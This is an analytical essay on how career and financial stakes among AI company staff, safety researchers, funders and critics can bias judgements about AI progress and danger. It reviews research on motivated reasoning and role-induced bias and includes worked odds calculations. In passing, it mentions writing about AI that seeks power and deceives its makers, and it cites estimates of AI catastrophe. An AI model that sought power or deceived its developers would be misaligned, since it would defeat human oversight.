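# Motivated reasoning and selected evidence among people whose careers depend on AI progress

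## Who has a stake in AI progress, and how a stake can reach a belief

Governments, investors and the public depend on a fairly small group of people to tell them how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will advance and how dangerous it may become. Many in that group have a stake in the answer, meaning they gain or lose something depending on which conclusion people accept. The obvious stakes are pay and shares, but grants, reputation, friends and a sense of purpose also count, and can be harder to give up than money.

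A stake creates a conflict of interest, meaning that the stake could distort a judgement others rely on, whether or not it does. One such distortion is motivated reasoning, in which a person handles evidence differently, usually without noticing, because he or she wants a particular conclusion. People who think the danger from AI is small accuse safety organisations of making their living from fear, and people who think it is large accuse company staff of protecting their shares. Either accusation might be true, but the accusers usually point to a stake and a belief without explaining how the stake produced the belief.

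### The people and their stakes

The largest sums belong to the staff of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies pay their researchers partly in shares. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, reported that when Anthropic priced its stock market flotation in November 2026, its 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion, or roughly $44 million each. The average is a poor guide to what a typical employee holds, because early hires own far more than recent ones; at least 400 employees stood to have $100 million or more. Staff other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35 per cent after the company's 2026 earnings, so much of this wealth will depend on the company's share price for some time. The Decoder's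 *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal, reported that average across about 4,000 employees and put it at about 34 times what major technology companies typically paid before going public.

Some of these employees are safety researchers, who study how AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Safety researchers outside the companies are funded mostly by donations, and American nonprofits must publish what they pay their leading staff. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of human extinction from AI, paid its head researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, $599,970 in 2024, up from $188,233 two years earlier. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, received $241,531 and its president, Nate Soares, $236,614, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. METR, a nonprofit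 that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, paid its top earner $243,560 that year. Including pay from a related organisation, the highest total was about $268,000. Contributions made up 99.7 per cent of METR's $13.6 million revenue, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*.

In 2024, MIRI's salaries depended less directly on keeping donors frightened than one might assume. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) lists 28 employees, expenses of $6.5 million and contributions of only $595,907. The institute was living on savings, much of them from 2021, when it took in nearly $26 million. But a nonprofit that spends its savings must eventually go back to its donors.

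A person's stake in a conclusion is what they would lose if the opposite conclusion won, and the size of their salary doesn't measure that. An engineer at a nonprofit who could double their pay at a frontier AI company has no financial reason to stay alarmed. Someone on a modest salary whose whole career consists of warnings might find it hard to earn a living after retracting them.

Grantmakers decide which of the nonprofits survive, and some grantmakers have money in AI themselves. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving. His *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* mentions that he already held various stocks whose value moves with AI. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, is its president. Company wealth is also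 about to become grant money. *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, and that Karnofsky has noted that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might review its safety claims. Transformer discloses in the same article that its main funder is Coefficient Giving. METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, while Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities and publishes data that forecasters use, accepts money from large AI companies.

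Professional forecasters have a less visible stake. The best known are superforecasters, people with top records in past forecasting tournaments and usually no special knowledge of the subject. Their reputations depend on being right, which is a good incentive for a forecaster, but it applies only to questions that someone eventually scores.

Critics and campaigners can have a stake too. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First, which backs candidates who favour AI safety rules, while the opposing group Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million that year on candidates who want lighter regulation. A writer has the same sort of stake whether subscribers pay to hear that AI is mostly hype or that it will kill them. Neither stake can be measured from public financial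 returns, because private individuals don't file them.

These stakes conflict on how dangerous AI is, but they mostly align on whether AI matters at all. The shareholder, the safety researcher and the AI grantmaker would all lose if AI turned out to be a modest technology, and of the people listed here only the professional doubter would clearly gain. So when an AI company and its safety critics agree that very powerful AI is near, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between opponents usually is.

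### Four routes from a stake to a stated belief

In the simplest case, a stake changes what a person says without changing what they believe. This is hard to detect from outside, as two readings of Anthropic's stock market filing show. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" in order to sound like a normal business. The Axios reporter Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, concluded from the same filing that the company was eager for every investor to know about existential risks. Neither could see what the executives privately believe, so a gap between their private and stated beliefs is only a possibility here.

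Where such a gap exists, teaching people to think clearly will not close it, because they already hold the belief that the evidence supports. The remedy is to make it safer to be candid, for example through anonymous surveys or legal protection for people who speak out. The journalist Jasmine Sun did this informally by talking off the record to researchers at frontier AI companies about what an ordinary 17-year-old should do to prepare for the future. Sun said in a June 2026 interview with Qureshi that almost all of them had no idea, and that many expected few jobs to be left.

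Motivated reasoning changes the belief itself. Karnofsky, who led work on the February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy, has argued for steering companies towards safety measures that don't slow them down. Transformer reports that critics see motivated reasoning in this. The argument would certainly attract someone whose fortune depended on the company, but it would also attract someone with no shares who had concluded that a slowdown was unachievable. To tell the two apart, one would need to know how Karnofsky treats equally good evidence for the other side, which psychologists try to test in their subjects when they study motivated reasoning.

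Anonymity does not correct motivated reasoning, because the motivated reasoner sincerely believes what they say. Removing the stake might help, and so might deciding in advance which results would count against the favoured view. Anthropic has tried removing the stake for a handful of people. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust of "financially disinterested trustees" with the power to elect a majority of the board, an arrangement that makes sense only if owning shares can bias judgement. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees, who do have a financial stake, to overrule the trust.

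Even someone who reasons faultlessly can reach false conclusions from filtered evidence, meaning evidence that came through a process more likely to pass on some results than others. A stake can affect beliefs indirectly in this way, because a job at an AI company determines which colleagues, internal results and arguments someone meets every day. Before joining Anthropic in November 2025, Carlsmith worried that the company might be an echo chamber. He called people in general "quite epistemically permeable" and planned to keep in touch with people who see AI differently. Filters operate outside the companies as well. Sun told Qureshi that when she writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask whether it is just marketing. People who read publications whose editors react this way will hear less about real advances than about doubtful ones. The remedy is to find other sources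 or estimate what the filter removed, rather than to sell one's shares, which would not change the filter.

A group can also hold a slanted set of beliefs without any member having changed their mind. This is a selection effect, which comes from who joined, who stayed and who spoke. Anthropic asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. The question presumably favours people who would do the work anyway because they already think it important. A company that screens out people who only want money may therefore end up with a staff whose beliefs are more uniform. Status also affects who joins. Sun said that "doomer" has become a low-status label in Silicon Valley and that it steers impressionable young people away from safety work. Departures, including the resignations of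 safety staff from AI companies, also affect which beliefs remain in the group. Members cannot correct for these effects by examining their own reasoning, so someone has to ask the people who never joined and those who left.

### The four routes in numbers

A little probability makes the difference between the routes exact. A prior is how probable a person thinks a claim is before seeing a given piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To combine them, one turns the prior into odds (the probability for, divided by the probability against) and multiplies:

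new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A careful reader might give a 20 per cent probability to the claim that within two years AI will do all the research work at some frontier AI company. The odds are then 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. One such company then announces that its new model has passed a hard research test. The reader thinks a pass has a 90 per cent chance if the claim is true and a 30 per cent chance if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75/1.75, or about 43 per cent. The table shows how a stake could affect this reader through each route.

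| Route | What differs | Believes | Says |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 43% | 43% |
| Saying what one does not believe | Only the statement | 43% | 20% |
| Motivated reasoning | Dislikes the claim, and treats the ratio as 1.5 | 27% | 27% |
| Filtered evidence | Does not know that the company ran five tests and announces only passes | 43%, where 23% would be right | 43% |
| Selection | Belongs to a group that attracts people with a prior of 60% | 82% | 82% |

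In the filtered case, each of the five independent tests still has a 30 per cent chance of a pass if the claim is false, so the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. If the claim is true, at least one pass is practically certain. The announcement is therefore only about 1.2 times more probable if the claim is true, and it should hardly change anyone's belief. The member of the selected group made no mistake with the evidence. He or she multiplied the odds by 3, as the careful reader did, and the whole difference between 43 and 82 per cent comes from what the two believed before the announcement.

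### Why AI leaves so much room

A rain forecast can be checked the next day, but an AI timeline, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, may take a decade to score. An estimate of a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe is compatible with almost any outcome. Some AI questions resolve within months, such as scores on a particular test, but those that careers and laws depend on tend to take longer. Until they resolve, motivated forecasters face no penalty for being wrong, and nobody has a long record of success on them by which to choose experts. Groups then tend to choose people whose arguments sound right, which in practice means people who agree with them.

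Vague terms make motivated reasoning easier. Two people can accept the same facts and still dispute whether a system is "safe" or counts as "general intelligence", and a speaker under pressure can shift from a strong meaning to a weak one without quite lying. Carlsmith's former team at Open Philanthropy summed up its hypotheses as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad", and giving each slogan definite content took at least one long report. The team wanted outsiders who did not trust its staff to be able to follow the reasoning and point out any mistake. Few organisations set themselves that standard, and Carlsmith says the team expected that most of its audience would never check the reasoning.

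AI companies also know the results of experiments that outsiders never see. Carlsmith expected to have access to confidential information at Anthropic, and agreed to get the company's approval for public writing about his own work there, though he remains free to write about AI otherwise. The people with the best access to the evidence often have the most money at stake, and an outsider who ignores them for that reason loses what they know.

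### Opposing stakes in one person

Knowing which side someone is on is seldom enough, because one person can have stakes on both sides, as Carlsmith does. His reputation rests on years of public writing about AI that seeks power and deceives its makers, so it would suffer if he decided that the danger was slight. He joined Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, and his job comes with shares, so he would also lose financially if the company slowed down or failed. He describes himself as substantially more worried than the typical Anthropic employee about misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, and thinks he might push harder for regulation. He says he will try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares fall, but concedes "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives".

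Two such stakes could cancel out only if they were equally strong and bore on the same belief. Here, reputation bears mainly on how dangerous AI is, while shares bear mainly on whether this particular company makes matters better or worse. A person can satisfy both stakes by concluding that AI is extremely dangerous and that their own employer is a good place to build it. Carlsmith does think that Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance, though he is less sure of it than he would like. That combination of views suits both of his stakes, and it may also be correct.

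## Motivated reasoning: how wanting a conclusion changes the handling of evidence

Whether Carlsmith, or anyone else with a stake, has reasoned in a motivated way depends on how they handled the evidence. For more than half a century, psychologists have studied motivated reasoning by giving people evidence they would like or dislike and observing what they do with it. They have found a real but fairly modest effect, some of which probably has causes other than motives.

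### What the term covers

The standard account comes from the psychologist Kunda (1990), who defines a motive in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, and use the methods they think best, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer and use the methods most likely to produce it. Kunda used "motivated reasoning" for both, but most later writers use it only for the directional kind, as this section does.

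People who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they succeed. They search their memory for supporting facts and rules without noticing that they would have recalled different ones if they had wanted a different conclusion, so they feel objective throughout.

Motivated reasoning differs from lying, since liars know that they don't believe what they say. It also differs from wishful thinking, in which people believe something merely because it is pleasant. Kunda and a colleague showed students a man's perfect score in a history quiz. Students who expected to play against him judged him less able than did students who expected him as a partner, and they thought luck mattered more in the game. But even his future opponents rated him above average, because a perfect score is hard to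 explain away. People believe what they want only as far as the evidence allows, so motives have the most influence where the evidence is ambiguous.

Confirmation bias is harder to separate from motivated reasoning. It means favouring what one already believes, whether or not one likes it. For example, a patient who dreads a diagnosis but expects it may notice every symptom that fits. The two usually coincide, because people enjoy being right, and someone who has built a career on a belief has strong reasons to want it to be true.

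Kunda suggests that a wish may work entirely through confirmation bias, by affecting only which question people ask themselves. Employees who ask "Is my company careful?" will tend to recall signs of care, because people testing an idea usually look for cases that fit it. If they asked "Is my company reckless?" instead, they would tend to find signs of recklessness in the same memories. In studies of this effect, students who were asked whether they were extraverted recalled more extraverted behaviour, and judged themselves more extraverted, than students who were asked about introversion.

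### Framing the question and choosing what to read

On a subject as complicated as AI risk, the answer can depend mostly on which question is asked. Seth Herd worked on the brain basis of cognitive biases for an American intelligence research programme before moving to AI safety in 2022. His *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* compares two arguments from 2022. Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, gave each a probability, multiplied them, and got about 5 per cent (he later raised it to 10). Soares, MIRI's president, listed three conditions that must all hold for things to go well, thought each unlikely, and put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent.

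If disaster requires six steps, each 60 per cent likely, its probability is about 5 per cent. If success requires three conditions, each 45 per cent likely, its probability is about 9 per cent, which leaves a 91 per cent chance of disaster. Someone with middling opinions about every component could reach either conclusion, depending on which list they started from. Herd does not think that either man is stuck in his framing, and nothing suggests that either chose it because of a personal stake. Herd looked for experiments that measure how far framing shifts beliefs of this kind, but found none close enough to this case to use.

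Psychologists know far more about how people choose what to read. Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, pooled 91 studies with about 8,000 participants. In a typical study, people chose from a list of titles, some supporting their view and some opposing it. Across the studies, people preferred the supporting titles by 0.36 standard deviations, a moderate effect. By the standard conversion, this is an odds ratio of 1.92, which means that people choosing from an evenly balanced list would pick their own side about 66% of the time. Albarracín told the Illinois News Bureau it was "good news" that people look at the other side about one time in three.

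Most of these studies can't show whether people defended a conclusion because they wanted it to be true or because they already believed it. Studies of health can help separate the two, because people sometimes believe bad news that they wish were false. *When freedom of choice leads to bias*, a study of how people search for health information, found that people facing a health threat chose reassuring material, possibly even when it contradicted their own opinion. That last result is tentative, but only wanting the reassurance to be true would explain it.

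### "Can I believe this?" and "Must I believe this?"

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich proposed in 1991 that people decide how much evidence is enough according to what they want to believe. They ask "Can I believe this?" of a welcome claim and look for some respectable evidence in its favour, but ask "Must I believe this?" of an unwelcome one and look for a flaw. Either search usually succeeds, because nearly every claim has some respectable evidence behind it and nearly every study has a flaw. Courts properly use a lower standard of proof in civil cases than in criminal ones, but a court would be biased if it chose the standard after seeing who the defendant was.

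Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, tested this idea with a well-known logic puzzle. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. People must pick the cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose E and 4, though nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule. Usually only about a fifth of people get the puzzle right.

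In the first experiment, 44 students at Cornell University filled in a questionnaire that sorted them into people with strong, changeable emotions and people without. They then had to choose from four cards, each representing one person, to test a rule that everyone in one of these groups dies early. Among students whose own group was said to die early, 46 per cent picked the right cards, compared with 10 per cent of the others. In a second experiment, 80 students tested ethnic or gender stereotypes. Among those testing a negative stereotype about their own group, 52 per cent chose correctly, compared with 16 per cent of everyone else.

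So disliking a conclusion made people reason better. About half of the threatened students did what a good scientist should. The bias appears only when they are compared with students who had no reason to object, few of whom did the same. If people judge AI in the same way, a company's critics will find real faults in its safety claims, and its staff will find real faults in the critics' arguments, but each side will overlook comparable faults in its own. An objection can't be dismissed just because a motive led someone to find it.

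### What people do with arguments

*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reports two experiments, with 126 and 136 politics students, on how people handle evidence about issues they care about, in this case gun control and affirmative action. In the first task, a computer showed students the sources of 16 hidden arguments, such as the National Rifle Association or a group opposed to handguns, and let them open eight. Taber and Lodge told them to be even-handed, because they would have to explain the issue to other students. The third of students who knew most about politics still took 70 to 75 per cent of their arguments from their own side. Knowledgeable opponents of gun control opened, on average, six arguments from their own side and two from the other.

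In another task, the students could not choose their arguments and had to rate the strength of four on each side while setting their feelings aside. Students with strong views or much political knowledge rated their own side's arguments as stronger, while those with weak views and little knowledge showed little or no such preference. The students with strong views or much knowledge also spent between a quarter and a half longer on each opposing argument, an extra four to seven seconds. When Taber and Lodge asked for their thoughts, they reported more about the opposing arguments, and almost all of those thoughts were hostile. They largely accepted arguments for their own side without questioning them.

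Although they had read a balanced set of arguments, the most knowledgeable third ended with views on affirmative action about 27 per cent more extreme than those they started with. This last result calls for caution, because Taber and Lodge point out that many earlier attempts to find such polarisation by measuring attitudes directly before and after had failed. They attribute the failures to tepid arguments and weak measurement.

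### Remembering and stopping

People sometimes misremember their own past in a convenient way. Kunda describes experiments in which students who had just read that caffeine was unhealthy recalled drinking less of it than students who had read the opposite. Memory for arguments is less consistently biased. *Do Attitudes Affect Memory?*, which reports a meta-analysis, found better memory for information that fit people's attitudes in some studies but not in others. People often attend closely to information that conflicts with their attitudes and remember it fairly well, perhaps because they spend extra time trying to refute it. Herd suspects that they may remember the most irritating opposing arguments rather than the best ones, which would leave them more familiar with the other side's weak arguments than its strong ones.

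Motives can affect when people stop thinking, and this bias is easy to overlook because every earlier step can be correct. If someone reads five arguments one at a time, each equally likely to favour either side, the side they welcome will have the majority half the time. If they instead stop as soon as the welcome arguments are ahead, and otherwise carry on to five, the chance that they finish with the welcome side ahead rises to 69 per cent. They have still judged every argument fairly, and anyone who checked their notes would find nothing wrong except that some lists were short. Dawson and colleagues describe this kind of early stopping as typical of people evaluating claims they like. Herd suspects that it has a large influence on complicated subjects, because people later remember the conclusion better than the reasoning.

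### The same behaviour from different priors

Critics in the 1970s argued that these findings could be explained without motives. A student who doubts the accuracy of a test he has just failed may want to protect his pride, but if he has years of good marks behind him, it is also reasonable for him to suspect the test. People with different stakes usually have different experience, which gives them different priors.

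The political scientist Andrew Little formally proved this objection in 2025, and Herd summarises the proof. If researchers have only a stand-in for motive, such as party membership, and do not know what people believed beforehand, then for any motivated reasoner there is an unmotivated one with a different prior who would end up with exactly the same beliefs. For example, the reader who disliked a claim about automated AI research started at 20 per cent, treated a likelihood ratio of 3 as if it were 1.5, and ended at 27 per cent. A reader who started at 11 per cent and used the correct ratio of 3 would also end at 27 per cent. Anyone who saw only the final figure could not tell which reader was biased.

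Priors can also explain why people find fault with unwelcome studies. Suppose that a researcher is 80 per cent sure that a safety technique works, and thinks that half the studies in the field are sound. Sound studies get the right answer, and unsound ones are no better than a coin toss. If a new study reports that the technique works, the probability that the study is sound is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 62 per cent.

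If a study with the same apparent methods reports that the technique fails, 0.2 replaces 0.8 and the answer is 29 per cent. An impartial researcher should therefore trust the study reporting failure less than half as much as the one reporting success. Taber and Lodge accept a version of this point, and say that one could replace "bias" with "skepticism" throughout their article.

But the same arithmetic does not justify becoming more extreme. The favourable study has a likelihood ratio of 3 and the unfavourable one a ratio of 1/3, so they cancel, and the researcher who reads both should still be 80 per cent sure. To end up 85 per cent sure, he would have to use his prior twice, once to discount the unfavourable study and again when combining his prior with the evidence. He could reach 85 per cent without this double counting only if he had trusted one side's sources more from the start, as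 many people do in politics.

The objection even applies to the card puzzle. Healthy students expect to live a long time, so a rule implying that they will die early seems improbable as well as unpleasant. Dawson and colleagues cite earlier work in which people solved the puzzle more often when they suspected that the rule was false. They ruled out familiarity with the stereotypes as an explanation, because students did no better on positive stereotypes about their own group, but they did not measure how probable the students thought each rule was.

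### Experiments that separate wishes from priors

Kunda addressed this problem by comparing people with the same priors but different wishes. She gave men and women an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who drank little did, but only when it described the risk as serious. Men showed no such difference, though they presumably knew as much about caffeine as the women did. Assigning the wish at random, as in the history quiz, is better still because it spreads priors evenly between partners and opponents.

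*The Fake News Effect* (2020) describes an experiment designed so that prior beliefs could not explain which messages people trusted. Participants answered factual questions on politically charged subjects by giving the number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was above or below their number, and judged whether it came from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong. Since they considered both possibilities equally likely, neither message gave them any reason to trust the source. They still trusted messages more when the messages suited their party.

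Herd reviews two recent experiments that support the same conclusion. Celniker and Ditto (2024) compared how people rated the methods of scientific studies when they knew the results and when they did not. Ratings fell sharply when the results were politically unwelcome. They also measured people's prior beliefs and found that beliefs and preferences had separate effects. But people report their beliefs imprecisely, so some of the apparent effect of preferences could be due to prior beliefs.

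Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) avoided that problem by creating the loyalty themselves. They gave participants a personality test, then randomly assigned them to "team France" or a similar team while telling them that their personality matched that nation's character. Even this weak attachment slightly changed which information people judged to be true.

Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, argues that earlier experimenters had not manipulated motives cleanly enough to settle the question. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, propose a test based on the order in which people learn facts. An impartial reasoner should reach the same belief whichever of two facts comes first. If learning who endorses a proposal changes how people treat everything they read afterwards, their final belief will depend on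 when they learn it.

Herd concludes that a good fraction of the effect comes from motivation, which seems a fair reading. But the best-controlled experiments use weak, artificial motives. Nobody can randomly assign people to spend ten years at an AI company, so the effects of the strongest stakes are the hardest to separate from the effects of experience. Little's proof applies to an observer who knows only that a researcher holds shares and expects AI to go well.

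### Are skilled reasoners more biased?

For some years many people believed that intelligence made the problem worse, because of an experiment by the legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues on what they called motivated numeracy. They showed people a table of results from an invented trial, in which the raw counts suggested the wrong answer and the proportions gave the right one. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better. When the same figures were about a ban on carrying handguns, they did better mainly if the correct answer suited their politics. As a result, political opponents who were good with numbers disagreed more than those who were not. In *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan concluded more broadly that goals can steer careful analysis as well as gut reactions.

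That lesson may be right, but Herd reports that the finding about skill did not replicate. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's updated beliefs with those of an unbiased Bayesian and found little evidence that analytic thinkers strayed further from that benchmark in the direction of their politics. Analytic thinkers ended up closer to it. Herd, however, reads the wider literature as showing that intelligence and expertise usually make little difference to bias in either direction.

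Taber and Lodge's results for knowledgeable students don't necessarily contradict this, because they measured political knowledge, not reasoning ability. Their 17-item quiz included a question about the share of Congress needed to override a veto. People who know a lot about politics can think of more counterarguments. They also have firmer priors, so honest disagreement and motivated reasoning are hardest to tell apart in this group. An AI researcher's technical skill is therefore no reason to think their forecasts are more motivated than a layperson's, but it doesn't make them impartial either.

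### Herd's estimate of the total

Most of the measured effects are modest. Herd puts the usual difference in how people rate congenial and uncongenial evidence at 8 to 16 per cent, but worries that small biases multiply because each step of reasoning supplies the material for the next. People also rely on others they trust, who have gone through the same steps with their own biases. Herd therefore counts eight stages and assigns each a factor by which it multiplies the odds of the favoured belief. The figures are for a "typical thinker", modelled on the average study participant.

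| Step | Own bias | Bias through trusted people | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a framing | 1.25 | 1.25 | Both guesses |
| Selecting evidence | 1.9 | 2 | Hart and colleagues; guess |
| Evaluating evidence | 1.12 | 1.12 | Rating experiments; rough guess |
| Remembering evidence | 1.1 | 1.1 | Recall experiments; guess |

The eight numbers multiply to 9.01. Because the biases won't always push in the same direction, Herd keeps only 70 per cent of the excess over 1, and the 70 per cent is another guess. That gives 1 + 0.7 × 8.01 = 6.61. Someone whose evidence justified even odds would instead believe the conclusion at odds of 6.61 to 1, or 87 per cent (Herd's table has 86 because it rounds down). The same method gives 58 per cent for a very careful thinker, 70 per cent for someone like an average scientist, and 98 per cent for a motivated person in an echo chamber.

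Herd calls these numbers little better than order-of-magnitude estimates and invites readers to substitute their own. Without the framing numbers and the social column, the three numbers based on experiments multiply to 2.34. After the same 70 per cent adjustment, 50 per cent becomes 66 per cent.

The largest remaining number, 1.9 for search, is also the least certain, because Hart and colleagues measured the ratio of articles people choose, which is not a likelihood ratio. Suppose that each article is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 for its own side, and that someone reads two articles supporting the view they favour for every one opposing it. After three articles, the surplus of one has moved them from 50 per cent to 55. After thirty articles in the same ratio, the surplus of ten has multiplied their odds by 1.2¹⁰, or 6.2, and they are at 86 per cent. If the articles mostly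 repeat one another, thirty provide little more evidence than three. And if readers remember choosing articles because they supported the favoured view, they should give that support little weight, and the right multiplier is close to 1. So 1.9 could be much too high or much too low. Without it, the two other experimental numbers raise 50 per cent to only 54.

The remaining numbers have a similar defect. Rating an argument 12 per cent higher does not necessarily multiply its effect on the odds by 1.12, since nobody knows how a rating on a seven-point scale translates into a change of belief. The stages also overlap. Taber and Lodge's students marked down opposing arguments partly because they could think of replies, so multiplying the bias in evaluation by the bias in memory probably counts some of it twice. However, Herd leaves out the tendency of people in a close community to adopt one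 another's conclusions and then treat the agreement as new evidence. Including this effect could make the total larger.

Small biases can still compound. Eight independent biases of only 10 per cent each, all in the same direction, would multiply the odds by 2.1, raising a probability of 50 per cent to 68 per cent, and someone checking any single step might well miss the bias. But even Herd's figures leave much of the disagreement about AI unexplained. Two people as biased as the average scientist, but in opposite directions, would end up with odds about 5 times apart. Carlsmith's original 5 per cent and Soares's 90 per cent are 171 times apart in odds, so most of that gap must have come from something else.

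## What financial stakes did to judgement in other professions

In an experiment, psychologists can have volunteers support a team for half an hour, but they can't reproduce the stakes of a career. Lawyers, auditors, stock analysts and drug researchers have careers in which one answer pays better than another, and many of their errors become known within a few years.

Experiments have shown that taking a side can change what people sincerely believe, but the sums at stake were tiny. Where large sums depend on a judgement, researchers have shown that published opinions tend to favour whoever pays, but have seldom shown whether people believed what they published.

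### Guessing what a judge will award

In the best-known experiments, the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues gave pairs of students the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case, in which the plaintiff wanted $100,000 after a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and they had half an hour to agree on a payment. If they failed, the plaintiff would get whatever a judge had awarded after reading the same file, and both would have to pay legal costs. The students did not know that the judge had awarded $30,560.

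Before bargaining, each student privately guessed the award and wrote down what a fair settlement would be. In the first study, from 1993, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged $14,527 more than the defendants', and their fair settlements averaged $17,709 more, according to a review by the law professor McAdams (1998). The students knew that the other side would not see these figures, so they had no reason to bluff. In a later version, described in *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff 1997), students earned money or marks towards a grade for accurate guesses, and the gap was still $21,783. Students are therefore unlikely to have guessed wrongly on purpose, since that would have hurt their chance of a reward.

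*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) describes an experiment to find out when bias enters, in which some students learned their role before reading the case file and others only afterwards. McAdams reports that 72 per cent of the pairs who knew their roles from the start reached a settlement, compared with 94 per cent of those who learned them afterwards. In the second group, the two sides' guesses did not differ, so a stake introduced after the reading did no measurable harm. Students in the first group had apparently read the testimony as plaintiffs or as defendants, which is motivated reasoning in the weighing of evidence.

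The size of this effect is in doubt. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Knowing their roles early again made students settle less often, but the drop was much smaller, and the Bayesian analysis gave most of the credibility to there being no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success, partly because the students' self-serving weighing of the legal arguments accounted for all of that drop, but this verdict seems generous. The fall from 94 to 72 per cent is probably an overestimate.

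### What a random role rules out

Practising lawyers also overrate their own cases, but this is weaker evidence, because lawyers have some choice about whom they work for. A lawyer who thinks regulators usually overreach may choose to work for companies that regulators sue. That lawyer's optimism about a client could come from a prior formed years earlier, which is the difficulty Little's proof describes.

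Assigning roles by coin toss removes that difficulty, as it did in Kunda's history quiz, because large groups of plaintiffs and defendants then start with the same prior beliefs on average. If the two groups read the same file and reach systematically different conclusions, their roles must have caused the difference.

*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann 2020) used this method with 391 students at two leading American law schools. Groups of three argued a real insider-trading case as if before the Supreme Court, with one student speaking for the government, one speaking for the accused trader, and one sitting as judge. In most classes, the students had held their roles for 40 minutes or less when Spamann asked them who would win. More than 50 per cent of the government's advocates predicted a government victory, compared with fewer than 20 per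 cent of the trader's advocates, with the student judges in between. Spamann reminded a random half of the later classes that they should now answer "as a neutral, sober observer", but this made no detectable difference. The two sides disagreed less in a class that had held its roles for five days than in those with half an hour to prepare.

When two groups give different odds on the same ruling, they can't both be right, so at least one is biased. The gap doesn't show which one, or whether both are.

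Spamann also doubts that "motivated reasoning" is the right name. In Engel and Glockner's earlier *Role Induced Bias in Court* (2014), the bias persisted after people had given up the role and no longer had a motive to favour anyone. They may have built a coherent story for their side and then been unable to see the evidence in any other way. A student who has spent half an hour composing arguments for the government has also been exposed to more arguments for that side. Assigning roles at random therefore isolates the effect of having a side, and wanting to win may be only part of that effect. The distinction hardly matters to a client who needs a sound prediction, but it matters a good deal to anyone designing a remedy, because people who give up a stake may keep the belief that came with it.

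### Auditors, and strangers who valued a company

Auditors tell investors whether a company's accounts follow the rules, and the company pays them for it. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors at a large American firm five cases that accounting rules left open. Half were asked to imagine working for the company, and half for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29 per cent of the time, and the second 21 per cent. The auditors' own valuations of the disputed items also leaned towards the company, but not by a statistically significant amount.

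Eight percentage points is a large difference, given that the client was imaginary and paid nothing. These auditors also had unusual reasons to be careful. All of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". But the experiment can't show whether the auditors believed in their approvals or just gave the answer a client would expect.

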